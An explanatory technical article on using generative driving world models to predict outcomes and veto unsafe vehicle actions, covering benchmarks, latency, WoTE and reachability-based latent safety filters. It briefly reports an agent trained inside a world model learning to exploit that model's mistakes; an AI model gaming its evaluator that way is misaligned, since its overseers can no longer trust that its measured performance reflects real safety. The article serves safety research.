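# Generative world models as a safety check on a vehicle's actions: evidence and limits

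## What is a driving world model, and what does it mean to veto an action with one?

A driving world model is a learned model that predicts how a traffic scene will change, given what a vehicle's sensors have observed so far and the action the vehicle is about to take. Some research systems use this prediction as a safety check. The planner, the software that chooses the vehicle's path, proposes an action, and the world model predicts what would follow. If it predicts a crash, the system vetoes the action, meaning it refuses to carry it out, and the vehicle takes a fallback action instead, such as braking to a stop.

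*The Safety Challenge of World Models for Embodied AI Agents* (Baraldi, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) defines a world model as one that takes the current observation and a "condition" and returns future observations over a short period. The condition can be a line of text or a set of boxes marking where objects should end up. For a safety check, it has to be an action, because the check compares the outcomes of different actions the vehicle could take.

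Some driving world models predict camera images, and others predict a bird's-eye view (BEV), a top-down map of the road and the road users around the ego vehicle (the vehicle whose actions the system is checking). Many first compress the scene into a latent state, a compact list of numbers, and predict the next latent state. In each case, the model can predict further ahead by using its own prediction as the starting point for the next one. The resulting sequence is a rollout, and the number of seconds it reaches ahead is its horizon. An error in an early prediction carries over into every later one.

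The word "generative" often means only that a model produces images. For safety a narrower sense matters more: the model learns a probability distribution over next scenes and can draw several different futures from it. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, wrote the distribution as

P(zₜ₊₁ | aₜ, zₜ, hₜ)

where z is the latent state, a the action and h the model's running memory of what came before. Two draws from the same starting point can differ. In one a pedestrian waits at the kerb, and in the other she steps out.

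Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems*, explain why a single best guess is not enough. A car is about to turn left across traffic with part of its view blocked. The most likely future is a clear road. A pedestrian emerging from behind the obstruction is less likely, but that possibility may determine whether accelerating is defensible. A model that returned only the most likely future would never show the pedestrian. Sampling several futures helps, but if the model gives her a 5% chance of stepping out, ten independent samples will all leave her out about 60% of the time. If the model does not represent the hidden space at all, no number of samples will include her.

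Jürgen Schmidhuber dates world models to his own work of 1990. According to *Deep Learning* (2020), he proposed that one network learn to predict the consequences of another's actions, so that the second could plan several steps ahead. In *Learning a Driving Simulator*, Santana and Hotz (2016) applied the idea to real highway video at the self-driving company comma.ai. In 2018, Ha and Schmidhuber trained agents inside a model's own predictions, and one agent learned to exploit the model's mistakes. Larger driving video models followed, including GAIA-1 and DriveDreamer in 2023 and Vista in 2024.

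The comma.ai model kept the road looking like a road for 100 frames, but it could not simulate curves. When Santana and Hotz started it on a bend, it soon straightened the lanes and went back to driving straight, so a safety check built on it would have approved a path off the road.

### Simulating, ranking and vetoing

Papers use the name "world model" for components that do different jobs. Some are offline simulators, which developers run on their own computers to generate traffic for training or testing driving software. Waymo uses its world model this way. *From Proxy Learning to Driving Decisions* (2026) describes a similar use, in which a planner learns to predict the future only as a training exercise. This may improve the planner, but the finished car need not consult any prediction when it picks a path. Neither use gives the vehicle a safety check.

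Ranking happens while the car is driving. The planner proposes a set of candidate trajectories, each a path with its timing for the next few seconds. The world model produces a rollout for each trajectory, a scoring function scores the rollouts, and the car follows the highest-scoring trajectory. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, gives the example of WoTE, which evaluates candidate trajectories with a bird's-eye-view (BEV) world model. *SAFER* (2026) describes a planner that scored 270 short candidate plans at a single step. The scoring function matters as much as the prediction because, as *From Proxy Learning to Driving Decisions* points out, a realistic prediction still has to be turned into a preference among the candidates.

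Ranking candidate actions always selects one, even when all of them are bad. A veto instead blocks any action whose predicted outcome crosses a limit, however well that action scores on progress or comfort. A safety filter enforces the veto by letting the planner's action through unless it would make the vehicle unsafe, in which case the filter substitutes a fallback action.

*AutoAgent0* (2026) shows how a warning can fail when the system only ranks it against other options. In a simulation, animals cross the road in front of a car that runs the planner from *SparseDriveV2* (2026). A rule-based monitor detects the conflict and proposes braking, but the car follows the planner's original path because it has a higher score. Later braking does not prevent the collisions. In the same encounter, the AutoAgent0 system blocks forward motion and holds the car still until the animals have passed.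 *AutoAgent0* selected this case to illustrate its own system, so the case shows how a warning can be overridden but not how often this happens.

Some systems fall between ranking actions and vetoing them. *Jev with Foresight* (Qu, Chen and Labi, 2026) pairs a world model with a decision model that chooses among five actions, such as changing lane or slowing down, twice a second. The world model's output labels some actions as leading to a collision or to danger. A written instruction tells the decision model not to choose those actions when a safe one exists, but nothing enforces it. In simulated highway merging, the decision model followed the instruction in 98.7% of the decisions where a safe action was available, and failed to follow it in about one in 77.

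### Missed hazards and false alarms

A veto misses a hazard when it lets a dangerous action through because the model predicted a safe outcome. It raises a false alarm when it blocks a safe action because the model predicted a danger that does not exist. A filter can easily eliminate missed hazards alone by blocking every action, or false alarms alone by blocking none. *EvoEye* (2026), which describes a collision monitor for driving software, therefore sets the goal of catching the largest possible share of unsafe scenes while keeping the share of safe scenes flagged below a fixed maximum.

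Qu and colleagues tested their world model on traffic recorded on two congested Californian freeways. It flagged 93% of the dangerous actions and raised false alarms on 10% of the safe ones. A much simpler predictor, which assumes that every other vehicle keeps its current speed and heading, raised false alarms on 17% of the safe actions.

Whether a 93% detection rate and a 10% false-alarm rate are good enough depends on how rare dangerous actions are. Suppose one proposed action in a hundred is dangerous. Out of 10,000 actions, the model would catch 93 of the 100 dangerous ones and miss 7, but it would also flag 990 of the 9,900 safe ones, so about 91% of its alarms would be false. If dangerous actions were ten times rarer, false alarms would outnumber true ones by about a hundred to one. Real driving is mostly uneventful, so any practical filter would be closer to the second case.

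A ranking system can tolerate many false alarms, since losing one good candidate matters little if another is nearly as good. When a filter checks a single proposed action, every false alarm triggers the fallback. Unneeded stops also carry risks. Ma and colleagues observe that repeated cautious waiting can end in deadlock or make others behave less predictably. A single missed hazard is worse than a single false alarm, but nobody would leave a filter switched on if it braked needlessly several times an hour.

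### A pedestrian at 50 km/h

A correct prediction is of no use if it comes too late. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, which is 13.9 m/s, and a pedestrian steps out ahead. With firm braking at 7 m/s², the distance it needs to stop is

v² / 2a = 13.9² / (2 × 7) ≈ 13.8 m

The car also travels about 7 m for every half second that passes before the brakes engage. If the system takes half a second to react, the car needs a total of about 20.7 m to stop, a distance it covers in 1.5 s at 13.9 m/s. The prediction must therefore arrive about 1.5 s before the unbraked car would hit the pedestrian.

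A late prediction can leave the car too little room to stop. If the prediction arrives 1.0 s before impact, the car spends half of that time reacting, has only 7 m left to brake, and hits the pedestrian at about 35 km/h. If it arrives 0.5 s before impact, the car hits the pedestrian without braking.

The warning time is r + v/(2a) for speed v, braking rate a and reaction time r, which gives 2.5 s at 100 km/h. The world model of Qu and colleagues predicts 2 s ahead, which would be enough at 50 km/h, with half a second to spare, but too short at 100 km/h. They label an action dangerous if it brings the time to collision (the time until two road users would meet if both kept their current speeds) below 1.5 s, the threshold for a traffic conflict in a safety model of the US Federal Highway Administration. This threshold matches the warning time in the pedestrian case, but a fixed 1.5 s suits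 only some speeds.

The same 1.5 s also limits the evidence available to the model. At an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 m/s, a pedestrian covers about 2 m in that time. If the point of impact is 2 m from the kerb, she is still at the kerb when the braking decision is due, so the model has to predict that she will step into the lane before she does.

### The test beds

Researchers seldom test such checks by letting cars approach real pedestrians. Instead, they use recorded traffic, which cannot respond to the car, or simulators, which can but look less realistic than recordings.

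NAVSIM is the most common benchmark built on recordings. Daniel Dauner and colleagues introduced it in *NAVSIM* (2024). Its standard test set, navtest, holds about 12,000 moments from real drives. At each one, the planner receives up to 1.5 s of camera and lidar data (lidar measures distance with laser pulses) and chooses a path for the next four seconds. It gets no new sensor data during that time and can't revise the path. A simple top-down simulation moves the ego vehicle along the path while all other road users repeat their recorded movements, so no one brakes or steps back to avoid it.

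The result is the PDM score, or PDMS:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

NC stands for no at-fault collision and DAC for staying on the drivable area. Hitting another road user or leaving the road sets one of them to zero, which makes the whole score zero. The rest of the score is a weighted average of progress along the route (EP), time to collision (TTC, which drops to zero if the car comes too close to a crash) and comfort (C). Very different plans can get the same score. A smooth plan that makes full progress but has a near miss scores 7/12, or 0.58, and a plan that keeps the car safely stopped can also score 0.58.

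On PDMS, usually scaled from 0 to 100, human drivers score 94.8 on navtest, and TransFuser, an established planner that uses cameras and lidar, scores 84.0. A network that receives only the car's motion and navigation goal, and therefore cannot see pedestrians, still scores 65.6. PDMS is a fair summary of driving quality but a weak test of whether a model foresees hazards. The recordings limit it further, because Dauner and colleagues dropped every scene in which the human driver's path scored below 80, which removed scenes in which the human caused a crash.

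Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) extended the benchmark in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*. Their score, EPDMS, also goes to zero if the vehicle runs a red light or drives against traffic, and it adds lane keeping and a second comfort measure to the average. It ignores a violation that the human driver also committed in the same scene. This avoids penalising sensible manoeuvres, such as crossing the centre line to pass an obstacle, though Cao and colleagues concede that it could hide real failures.

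They also added a second stage. After the first four seconds, the planner is given computer-generated views from positions near where its path could have ended, and the views closest to its actual end point count most. Other vehicles now respond to the ego vehicle by a simple rule, but pedestrians still repeat their recorded paths. The best score on this two-stage test, called navhard, was 56.6 in March 2026. Some papers report EPDMS on the older navtest scenes without the second stage, which Cao and colleagues discourage, and those scores can't be compared with navhard scores. Across 83 planners, scores from the two-stage method had a correlation of 0.89 with scores from a full simulator, but Cao and colleagues do not claim a similar correlation with driving on real roads.

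CARLA and MetaDrive are simulators that allow closed-loop tests, in which the vehicle's actions change what it meets next. CARLA renders streets and traffic with computer graphics. Many groups use it through Bench2Drive, a set of 220 routes covering 44 kinds of interaction. According to *DriveDPO* (2025), Bench2Drive's two main measures are the success rate, which counts routes finished in time without a traffic violation, and the driving score, which combines the distance completed with penalties for violations. MetaDrive assembles varied road scenes for reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, including from simulated crashes.

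The simulators lack realism because their rendered images differ from real camera images and convincing traffic behaviour is hard to program. Results also vary more between training runs in CARLA than in NAVSIM, so a small gain in CARLA means little unless the researchers have repeated the training.

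## How does a car check a planned action against imagined futures?

A car that checks its plans with a world model proposes candidate trajectories, simulates each one with the model, scores the results, and then ranks or rejects the candidates. It repeats this process as it begins to follow the chosen path and new sensor data arrive. A four-second plan is therefore usually replaced long before the car has driven all of it.

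Repeating the check can catch hazards missed earlier, because a pedestrian absent from one rollout may appear in the next. It also limits the time available for each check, because the car keeps moving while the computer works.

### Proposing the candidates

The check can only choose among the paths it receives, so if none of them includes braking, even a perfect prediction can't produce a braking plan. Many planners use a fixed set of paths, which their developers build by grouping similar paths from recorded human driving and keeping one from each group. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a set of 8,192 such paths and tries 256 of them in most of its tests. Such a set covers everyday driving well, but it probably includes few emergency swerves, since the recorded drivers seldom make them.

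A world model can also predict futures before the planner proposes candidate paths. In *MindDrive* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), the world model first predicts how the scene would change under each of several broad intentions. The planner then creates a path to fit each prediction, and a small vision-language model, which processes images and text together, scores the paths.

### Video, maps and latent states

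A world model can predict camera images, bird's-eye-view (BEV) maps or latent states, and this choice determines which dangers are easy to check for and which the prediction might omit.

The earliest of these checks used video. *Driving into the Future* (2023) introduced Drive-WM, which generated a video from several camera views for each possible manoeuvre and chose a trajectory by scoring the images. Video is useful because a person can watch it and judge whether the prediction makes sense, and because ordinary object detectors work on it.

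Software, however, has to recover distances from the pictures. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), which presents a video model trained partly on real accidents, runs a detector on each generated frame. The method calculates the distance to a road user from the bottom of the detector's box, which it assumes is where the road user touches the ground. Just before a collision, the bumper or the edge of the picture can hide that point, so the method needs a separate rule for near objects. If the detector misses a pedestrian in a blurred frame, the method treats that pedestrian as absent.

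A BEV map makes it simple to check a plan for collisions and road departures. If the car's outline overlaps a cell that another vehicle occupies, the plan ends in a collision, and if the outline leaves the road area, the plan leaves the road. But the map records only the categories it has labels for. In WoTE, the main example below, these are background, road, walkways, centre lines, static objects, vehicles and pedestrians, so the map doesn't show a brake light or the direction in which a pedestrian is looking. The features beneath the map may still carry this information, but the map doesn't directly train the model to preserve it.

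Latent states are compact, but a person can't tell from looking at one whether it contains a crash. A small extra network, called a prediction head, has to estimate the danger, and it needs examples of danger to learn from. *RISE* (Lu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested how much these examples matter by giving a risk head pairs of clips, one hazardous and one safe, and counting how often it rated the hazardous clip as riskier. A head trained without artificially generated accident videos did so 49–52% of the time, which is about chance. Including those videos in training raised the figure to 93–96%. The test accidents came from the same video generator as the training accidents, so some of that gain may reflect familiarity with the generator's style.

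The result is consistent with a criticism in *PlanWAM* (2026), which presents another planner that predicts latent states. The paper argues that researchers working on such models have mostly asked how to predict the future state more accurately, and less often what that state should contain.

### Scoring a rollout

Once a rollout exists, the system has to weigh a possible collision against progress and comfort. A common way to do this copies the structure of PDMS but fills it in with predicted outcomes:

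R = S × (5·TTC + 5·P + 2·C) / 12

Every term lies between 0 and 1. S is a safety gate, TTC measures how long the car keeps a safe distance, P is progress and C is comfort. Because S multiplies everything else, a plan's speed and smoothness can't fully make up for a predicted crash.

*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* defines S, TTC, P and C for a four-second rollout. S is 1 if the car never comes within 0.5 m of another road user. If it first does so after t seconds, S is 0.5 × t/4, so an early collision lowers S more than a late one. TTC is the time until the car first comes within 1 m of another road user, divided by four seconds, or 1 if that never happens. P, in its basic form, compares the distance covered with the distance the car would cover at a reference speed. C falls as acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) increase.

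The car from the earlier example is travelling at 50 km/h, with a pedestrian in its lane 28 m ahead. One candidate action is to continue at the same speed, and the other is to brake immediately at 7 m/s². We assume that the world model predicts both outcomes correctly and that the reference speed is the car's current speed, and we leave out jerk to keep the sum short.

| | Carry on | Brake |
|---|---|---|
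| Predicted outcome | within 0.5 m of her after 1.98 s | stops 14 m short |
| S | 0.25 | 1 |
| TTC | 0.49 | 1 |
| P | 1 | 0.25 |
| C | 1 | 0.07 |
| Weighted average without the gate | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| Final score R | 0.19 | 0.53 |

Without the gate, the car would drive into the pedestrian, because continuing gets the maximum score for progress and comfort. The gate ranks braking above continuing. The scores differed more in a real pedestrian-crossing scene from the same paper, where continuing scored 0.06 and braking scored 0.98.

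### When every candidate is bad

If the pedestrian instead steps out only 12 m ahead, both rollouts end in a collision, because braking at 7 m/s² takes 13.8 m. Carrying on brings the car within half a metre of her after 0.83 s and scores 0.07. Braking delays that moment to 1.18 s but scores only 0.03, since the plan makes little progress and is very uncomfortable. The formula doesn't include impact speed, so a system that picks the higher-scoring plan carries on and hits her at 50 km/h, although braking would have cut the impact speed to about 18 km/h.

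The paper's full method guards against this mistake. It first runs a rollout in which the car continues as it was. If that rollout contains a warning, P rewards slowing down instead of distance. Braking then scores 0.06 and carrying on scores 0.03, so braking correctly ranks higher. This works only if the rollout shows the conflict, and the system still selects the higher-scoring action without indicating that both options are terrible.

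Unlike ranking, a veto needs a threshold and a fallback action. The car could reject every plan with S below 1. In the 12 m case, it would reject both candidates and brake as hard as it can. The crash might still happen, but at a lower speed.

The threshold should apply to the safety gate, not the total score. Braking for the pedestrian at 28 m scored 0.53 in total, while a smooth plan that makes full progress but has a near miss scores at least 0.58. A cut-off of 0.55 on the total would block the safe stop and allow the near miss.

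Choosing the fallback is hard because the right action depends on the situation. Braking to a stop suits a city street better than the fast lane of a motorway, and at 12 m it comes too late. Some filters therefore use a safety value function, which estimates whether the car can still escape a crash, not just whether the current plan leads to one. Other designs do not veto the plan outright. In *DriveReferee* (Yu, Parikh and colleagues, 2026), the planner draws more candidates when its default plan raises an alarm, but keeps the default if none is clearly better.

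### WoTE

*End-to-End Driving with Online Trajectory Evaluation via BEV World Model* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes WoTE, short for world model for trajectory evaluation. WoTE starts with 256 paths from recorded human driving. A network combines camera and lidar data into a small bird's-eye-view (BEV) grid of features, which can be as coarse as 8 by 8 cells, and adjusts each path to fit the scene. The world model takes this grid and one path and predicts the grid two seconds ahead, then uses that prediction to predict the grid at four seconds. It does this for all 256 paths in parallel.

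A reward model reads the present and predicted grids and estimates six quantities for each path. Five are the PDMS components NC, DAC, TTC, EP and C. The sixth, I, measures how closely the path resembles what a human driver would do. Written without the logarithms that Li and colleagues use, the winning path is the one with the highest value of

I^0.1 × NC^0.5 × DAC^0.5 × (5·TTC + 5·EP + 2·C)

This is a soft gate, with no threshold below which WoTE will not drive. If the reward model estimates only a 25% chance of avoiding a collision, the square root turns that into a factor of 0.5, which halves the path's score. The path may still win if the alternatives score lower.

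A recording shows only what followed from the path the driver took, so recordings alone cannot train such a model to predict the consequences of other paths. Li and colleagues use a traffic simulator to play out those paths and supply the future maps and scores. WoTE therefore learns the consequences of untaken paths from the simulator's rules rather than from observed events.

Their ablation, a test that removes parts of a system to see what each contributes, measured the effects of scoring and prediction separately. A planner that produced a single path without evaluating it reached a PDMS of 81.0. Scoring many paths from the present scene alone raised this to 83.2, and adding the predicted future raised it to 85.6, so prediction added about as much as scoring. The no-collision component rose from 96.4 to 97.1 and then to 98.0. Splitting the rollout into two steps also helped, since a single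 four-second step reached a PDMS of only 84.0.

In a second ablation, WoTE chose paths using only the five predicted PDMS components, and its no-collision score was 96.5, about the same as without any evaluation. When it chose only by resemblance to human driving, the score was 97.9. The five components include progress, which may have favoured faster paths, so the comparison doesn't isolate the collision estimate. Still, much of WoTE's protection against collisions seems to come from staying close to human driving. This is weak support for using its predicted safety scores as a veto, particularly in unusual situations where human examples are scarce.

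With longer training, WoTE scored 88.3 on navtest, according to the paper's results table (the text gives 87.1). Planners from 2026 have scored higher, including DriveReferee at 92.0. The benchmark somewhat favors WoTE, because WoTE's reward model trains on the same quantities that PDMS measures. In closed-loop tests on Bench2Drive, WoTE successfully completed 31.4% of the 220 routes, against 30.0% for the planner it builds on, a difference of three routes.

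MindDrive scored slightly higher than WoTE on navtest, at 88.9. The MindDrive paper also reports results for both on Navsafe, a selection of rare and risky scenes such as unprotected left turns, roundabouts and bad weather. MindDrive scored 67.5 there and WoTE scored 65.3. WoTE's drivable-area score fell from 96.8 on navtest to 71.9 on Navsafe, while its no-collision score rose marginally to 98.7. DiffusionDrive, a planner without a world model, had more collisions than WoTE (a no-collision score of 96.6) but made more progress and scored higher overall, at 66.1. In these scenes, WoTE's BEV rollouts were associated with fewer collisions but did not reliably keep the car in the drivable area.

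### A language model proposes, a world model checks

The system in *Reason–Imagine–Act* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026), tested in the CARLA simulator, comes closer to a true veto. A large language model reads a description of the traffic and picks a general action, such as slowing down or changing lane. Most actions come in three strengths. The world model simulates one second of each version, and the system chooses the one with the lowest penalty.

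The penalty depends mainly on d, the smallest predicted distance to another road user in metres. It is (8 − d)² when d is below 8, plus 100 when d is below 3, with a further penalty for drifting sideways. A gap of 3.1 m therefore adds 24 points, and a gap of 2.9 m adds 126. The penalty only ranks the options, so two fixed rules add a veto. The first triggers a fallback, which can be emergency braking, before any rollout if a frontal collision is imminent. The second overrides the choice if every rollout breaks a critical limit. The language model also receives the outcome of each check as text, for use in its next decision.

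In 1,000 simulated trips, the full system crashed in 0.2% and reached its destination in 51%. Without the world model, the same language model crashed in 0.4% and arrived in 30%. That is two crashes against four, far too few to show that the check prevents collisions. The check more clearly reduced needless caution, as hard braking fell from 207 events per route to 25. Without predictions of risk, the software that carried out the language model's decisions tended to act conservatively.

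The test was also easier than real driving because the simulator supplied the state of the surrounding traffic directly, so the system never had to find a pedestrian in a camera image. After one second, the predicted positions were off by 0.85 m on average, which is tolerable against a 3 m limit. But a one-second horizon gives enough warning only up to about 25 km/h, assuming firm braking and half a second to react.

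### How long the check takes

That half second has to cover sensing, computing and building brake pressure, so the world model can use only part of it. Published times for world models range from 0.02 seconds to more than 90 seconds. The last column shows how far a car at 50 km/h travels in that time.

| System | Prediction | Work timed | Time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WoTE | BEV map | 256 candidates, 4 s ahead | 0.019 s | 0.3 m |
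| RISE | latent states | one scene, 2.4 steps on average | 0.29 s | 4 m |
| AD-E2E-JEPA | latent states | 256 candidates, 4 s ahead | 0.8 s | 11 m |
| AD-E2E-JEPA | latent states | 8,192 candidates, 4 s ahead | 18.2 s | 253 m |
| Neutral world model | camera video | 1 candidate, 4 s ahead | 23.1 s | 321 m |
| JEPA-WM | latent states | 256 candidates, 4 s ahead | 101 s | 1.4 km |

The times come from different data-centre and workstation processors, so small differences mean little, but large ones determine which models a car could use. The neutral world model, the accident-trained video model from *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models*, needs 23 s to generate four seconds of video, so the events it predicts are over before the prediction is ready. That is too slow to prevent a crash, though the model can still be used to show whether a world model has learned how crashes happen.

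Latent models can also be slow. JEPA-WM, an earlier latent model that Zhu and colleagues adapted to driving, keeps a detailed grid of image features and takes 101 s. AD-E2E-JEPA compresses the grid to a sixteenth as many patches and each patch to a quarter of its length, which cuts the time to 0.8 s.

Even a delay of 0.8 s is longer than the whole reaction time in the pedestrian example. With that delay and instant brakes, the car needs about 1.8 s of warning instead of 1.5 s. If each pass through the loop has to finish before the next begins, a pedestrian who appears just after a pass has started isn't taken into account until the next one. The delay can then approach 1.6 s, which raises the warning needed to about 2.6 s. For WoTE, waiting for the next pass adds less than 0.02 s.

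Besides its speed, AD-E2E-JEPA differs from a safety check in how it chooses a path. It picks the one whose predicted end state most resembles a goal image. In the tests, that image was the real camera view from four seconds later, which a car on the road would not have. A path whose end state resembles the goal can also hit something on the way. With 256 candidates, the system scored 84.1 when Zhu and colleagues left out the safety multipliers of EPDMS and 67.3 when they included them. Trying all 8,192 candidates raised the full score to 72.9, but each decision took 18 s.

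RISE saves time by adjusting how far ahead it predicts in each scene. Each step adds one second to the rollout, up to four on NAVSIM. After each step, one small network estimates how much a longer rollout would improve the plan, and a second compares that gain with the extra computation required and either continues or stops. Lu and colleagues report an average of 2.40 steps and 287 ms per scene, with an EPDMS of 90.8 on navtest. Stopping at random took 264 ms and scored 89.5.

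Lu and colleagues also found that predicting further ahead can lower a plan's score. In the 1,248 test scenes where the plan scored best with no rollout, a full four-step rollout lowered the average score from 89.9 to 88.4. In the 2,180 scenes where four steps scored best, the full rollout raised the average from 88.5 to 91.1. They grouped the scenes after seeing which rollout length scored best in each, so some pattern like this would appear even if the differences were partly noise.

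RISE informs planning but does not veto actions. It predicts one future from the car's recent motion and supplies it to the planner, without testing each candidate action separately. Its stopping rule would also need rethinking for a safety check. The scenes that Lu and colleagues show as needing no rollout are open roads with little traffic nearby. Skipping the prediction there barely affects average performance, but it leaves the car without a forecast if a pedestrian then steps out.

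## How can a filter act before it is too late to escape?

A rollout can end without a crash even though a crash is about to become unavoidable. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) with a stopped obstacle 15 m ahead. The planner proposes holding that speed, and the world model predicts the next second. The rollout ends 1.1 m short of the obstacle, so the check finds no crash and approves the action. A tenth of a second later the gap is 13.6 m. The next rollout shows the crash, but the car now needs 13.8 m to stop, even with firm braking at 7 m/s² and brakes that respond instantly.

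Here the car would hit the obstacle at about 6 km/h. If it were travelling at 100 km/h with the same one-second check, it would hit the obstacle at about 70 km/h.

A longer horizon reveals a crash sooner, but a filter that brakes for every predicted crash may then brake too early. At 50 km/h, a four-second rollout at constant speed shows a crash from 56 m away, when the car still has four times the room it needs to stop. The filter should therefore check whether the car could still escape after taking the proposed action, rather than whether a crash appears within the horizon.

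### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability is a method from control theory for working out when it is too late to escape failure. It starts from a margin function, ℓ, which gives the distance between the present state and failure. For the car, the margin can be the gap to the obstacle in metres. States with a negative margin make up the failure set.

From the margin, the method computes a safety value, V. This is the smallest margin the car will ever have if it takes the best possible action at every step from now on. If V is positive, some sequence of actions avoids failure. If V is negative, no sequence does, even though nothing has gone wrong yet. With z for the present state and z′ for the state that follows an action, V satisfies

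V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over actions of V(z′) }

Taking the minimum keeps the value from the worst moment on a path, so a path through an obstacle counts as unsafe even if it ends clear of the obstacle. Taking the maximum means assuming that the car will choose its best option next. Always choosing that option is the best escape policy, so the same calculation provides both the reason for a veto and the fallback action.

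The filter predicts the state that would follow the planner's action. If V of that state exceeds a threshold, the car executes the action. Otherwise, it executes the escape policy.

In the braking example, suppose the car can only carry on or brake in a straight line. The best escape is then to brake fully, and V is the gap minus the stopping distance:

V = gap − v² / 2a

At 15 m, V is 15 − 13.8 = 1.2 m. V falls to −0.2 m if the car carries on for 0.1 s, but stays at 1.2 m if it brakes. The general formula gives the same value, min{15, max(−0.2, 1.2)} = 1.2. The table covers the car's approach at constant speed, with a threshold of zero.

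| Gap now | One-second rollout | V after carrying on for 0.1 s | Filter's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.8 m | no crash | 2.6 m | carry on |
| 16.4 m | no crash | 1.2 m | carry on |
| 15.0 m | no crash | −0.2 m | brake |
| 13.6 m | crash | −1.6 m | brake, but too late |

The filter brakes at 15 m and stops the car 1.2 m short, so the car never reaches the state in the last row. A threshold of 2 m would make it brake one step earlier and stop 2.6 m short. Adding the half-second reaction time from the earlier examples lowers V by about 7 m, which moves the last safe braking point back to 20.7 m. If the car could also swerve into an empty lane, V might stay positive at much smaller gaps, because the maximum is taken over every available action.

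Most scenes have no such simple formula. Developers can compute V on a grid of all possible states, but according to *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), this doesn't scale beyond six continuous dimensions. A car's position, heading and speed plus one pedestrian's position and velocity already make eight dimensions.

### Latent shielding

*Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) introduced latent shielding, an early filter of this kind that used a learned model and kept the fixed horizon. It adds a network to a world model to label each latent state safe or unsafe. The shield simulates several futures that begin with the proposed action and then follow the agent's usual behaviour. If the share of futures containing an unsafe state exceeds a threshold, the shield tries other actions until it finds one with a safe future.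 With ten simulated futures and the threshold of 0.15 that He and colleagues used, the shield allows an action if one future contains an accident but blocks it if two do.

The shield was tested in Cliff Driver, a simple simulation in which a car has to get close to a cliff edge quickly without going over. The controls sometimes stick and repeat the previous action. When they stuck half the time, the car averaged 0.54 violations per episode without the shield and 0.18 with it, though results varied widely between episodes. When they stuck only 10% of the time, the car never went over the edge with or without the shield, but it earned less reward for approaching the edge with the shield on.

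The shield looked six steps ahead in this test, so it could approve an action whose harmful consequences came later. It also assumed that the agent would behave as usual after the proposed action, so it did not check whether evasive action could still prevent the accident. If it found no safe alternative, it took a random action, which is a poor substitute for braking.

### Latent safety filters

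Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, replaced the fixed horizon with a safety value computed inside a world model. They first train the world model on recorded observations and actions. A classifier then learns from images labelled safe or failed, and its output becomes the margin of each latent state. Finally, reinforcement learning produces V and the escape policy by trying out actions in the model's imagination, using the formula

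V(z) = (1 − γ)·ℓ(z) + γ·min{ ℓ(z), max over actions of E[V(z′)] }

The discount γ, a number below 1, makes the learning settle on a single answer. E is an average over the possible next states that the model predicts, so it can hide rare dangers. Suppose a pedestrian has a 5% chance of stepping out, and V is −10 m if she does and 5 m if she doesn't. The average is 4.25 m, so a filter with a threshold near zero lets the car proceed. Nakamura and colleagues note that the formula could use the worst of several samples instead, which would make the filter more cautious.

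Nakamura and colleagues first tested their filter on a simulated car simple enough for an exact solution. The car moved at a constant 1 m/s, couldn't brake, and had to steer around a round obstacle with a radius of 0.5 m. The filter received only an image of the scene and the car's heading. Compared with the exact solution, it misclassified as safe about 1.4% of the states in which a collision was unavoidable, and misclassified as unsafe about 2.7% of the states in which the car could still avoid one. The researchers then started the car from 250 states in which the exact controller could avoid the obstacle. The learned escape policy avoided it from 240 of them, and a policy trained with the car's true position and dynamics avoided it from 246, so learning from images reduced performance only slightly in this setting.

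The filter was less accurate when its world model was trained only on data from a car that drove straight or turned left. It then marked states as unsafe when the car could escape only by turning right. Gaps in the training data can therefore cause false alarms as well as missed hazards.

A second simulation showed that V can turn negative before a failure happens. A robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking them over. In one failed attempt, V turned negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip. The classifier did not detect failure until step 28, when they had fallen. Over 50 attempts, the filter cut the failure rate from 36% to 20%.

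Nakamura and colleagues also tested a real robot arm that picked up an open bag of Skittles. With a deliberately poor control policy, the arm spilled sweets in 11 of 15 attempts. Adding the filter reduced this to 4, and three of those spills were a single sweet. The filter didn't hinder a well-trained policy. It also worked on Skittles bags of other colours, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which are stiffer. The image encoder may have represented the new bags as similar to the old ones, although the world model had not been trained on how they move. Similarly, a filter for a car might cope with a new paint colour but fail on a new road surface.

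The filter is also fast, because the long-range computation happens during training. While the robot is moving, the filter only has to predict one step and evaluate V once. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) measured 18 ms per step for this kind of filter on a robot arm, using a high-end graphics card. A car at 50 km/h covers 0.25 m in that time.

### Setting the constraint at run time

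Nakamura and colleagues' filter learns one definition of failure, and changing that definition requires recomputing V. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) removed this restriction by letting a user specify the failure with an image. For example, a user can provide a picture of objects in one corner of a table to instruct a robot not to sweep anything there.

AnySafe measures how similar the present scene is to the forbidden image, and treats the scene as a failure when the similarity passes a limit. The world model's own latent states were a poor basis for this comparison, so Agrawal and colleagues trained an additional network to bring out the features that matter for failure, such as an object's position. During training, any image from the world model's data can serve as the forbidden one, so V learns to handle many constraints.

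Agrawal and colleagues tested AnySafe on a simulated car like the one Nakamura and colleagues used, with 50 different forbidden positions. AnySafe misclassified about 8% of the unsafe states as safe, compared with 4% for a filter trained for a single fixed obstacle. Without the additional network, it misclassified 48%. The escape policy kept the car safe for 92% of the starting states, about the same as the single-obstacle filter's 91%. On a real robot arm, AnySafe also handled a forbidden region that lay between two regions for which Agrawal and colleagues had trained separate filters. None of the separate filters detected it.

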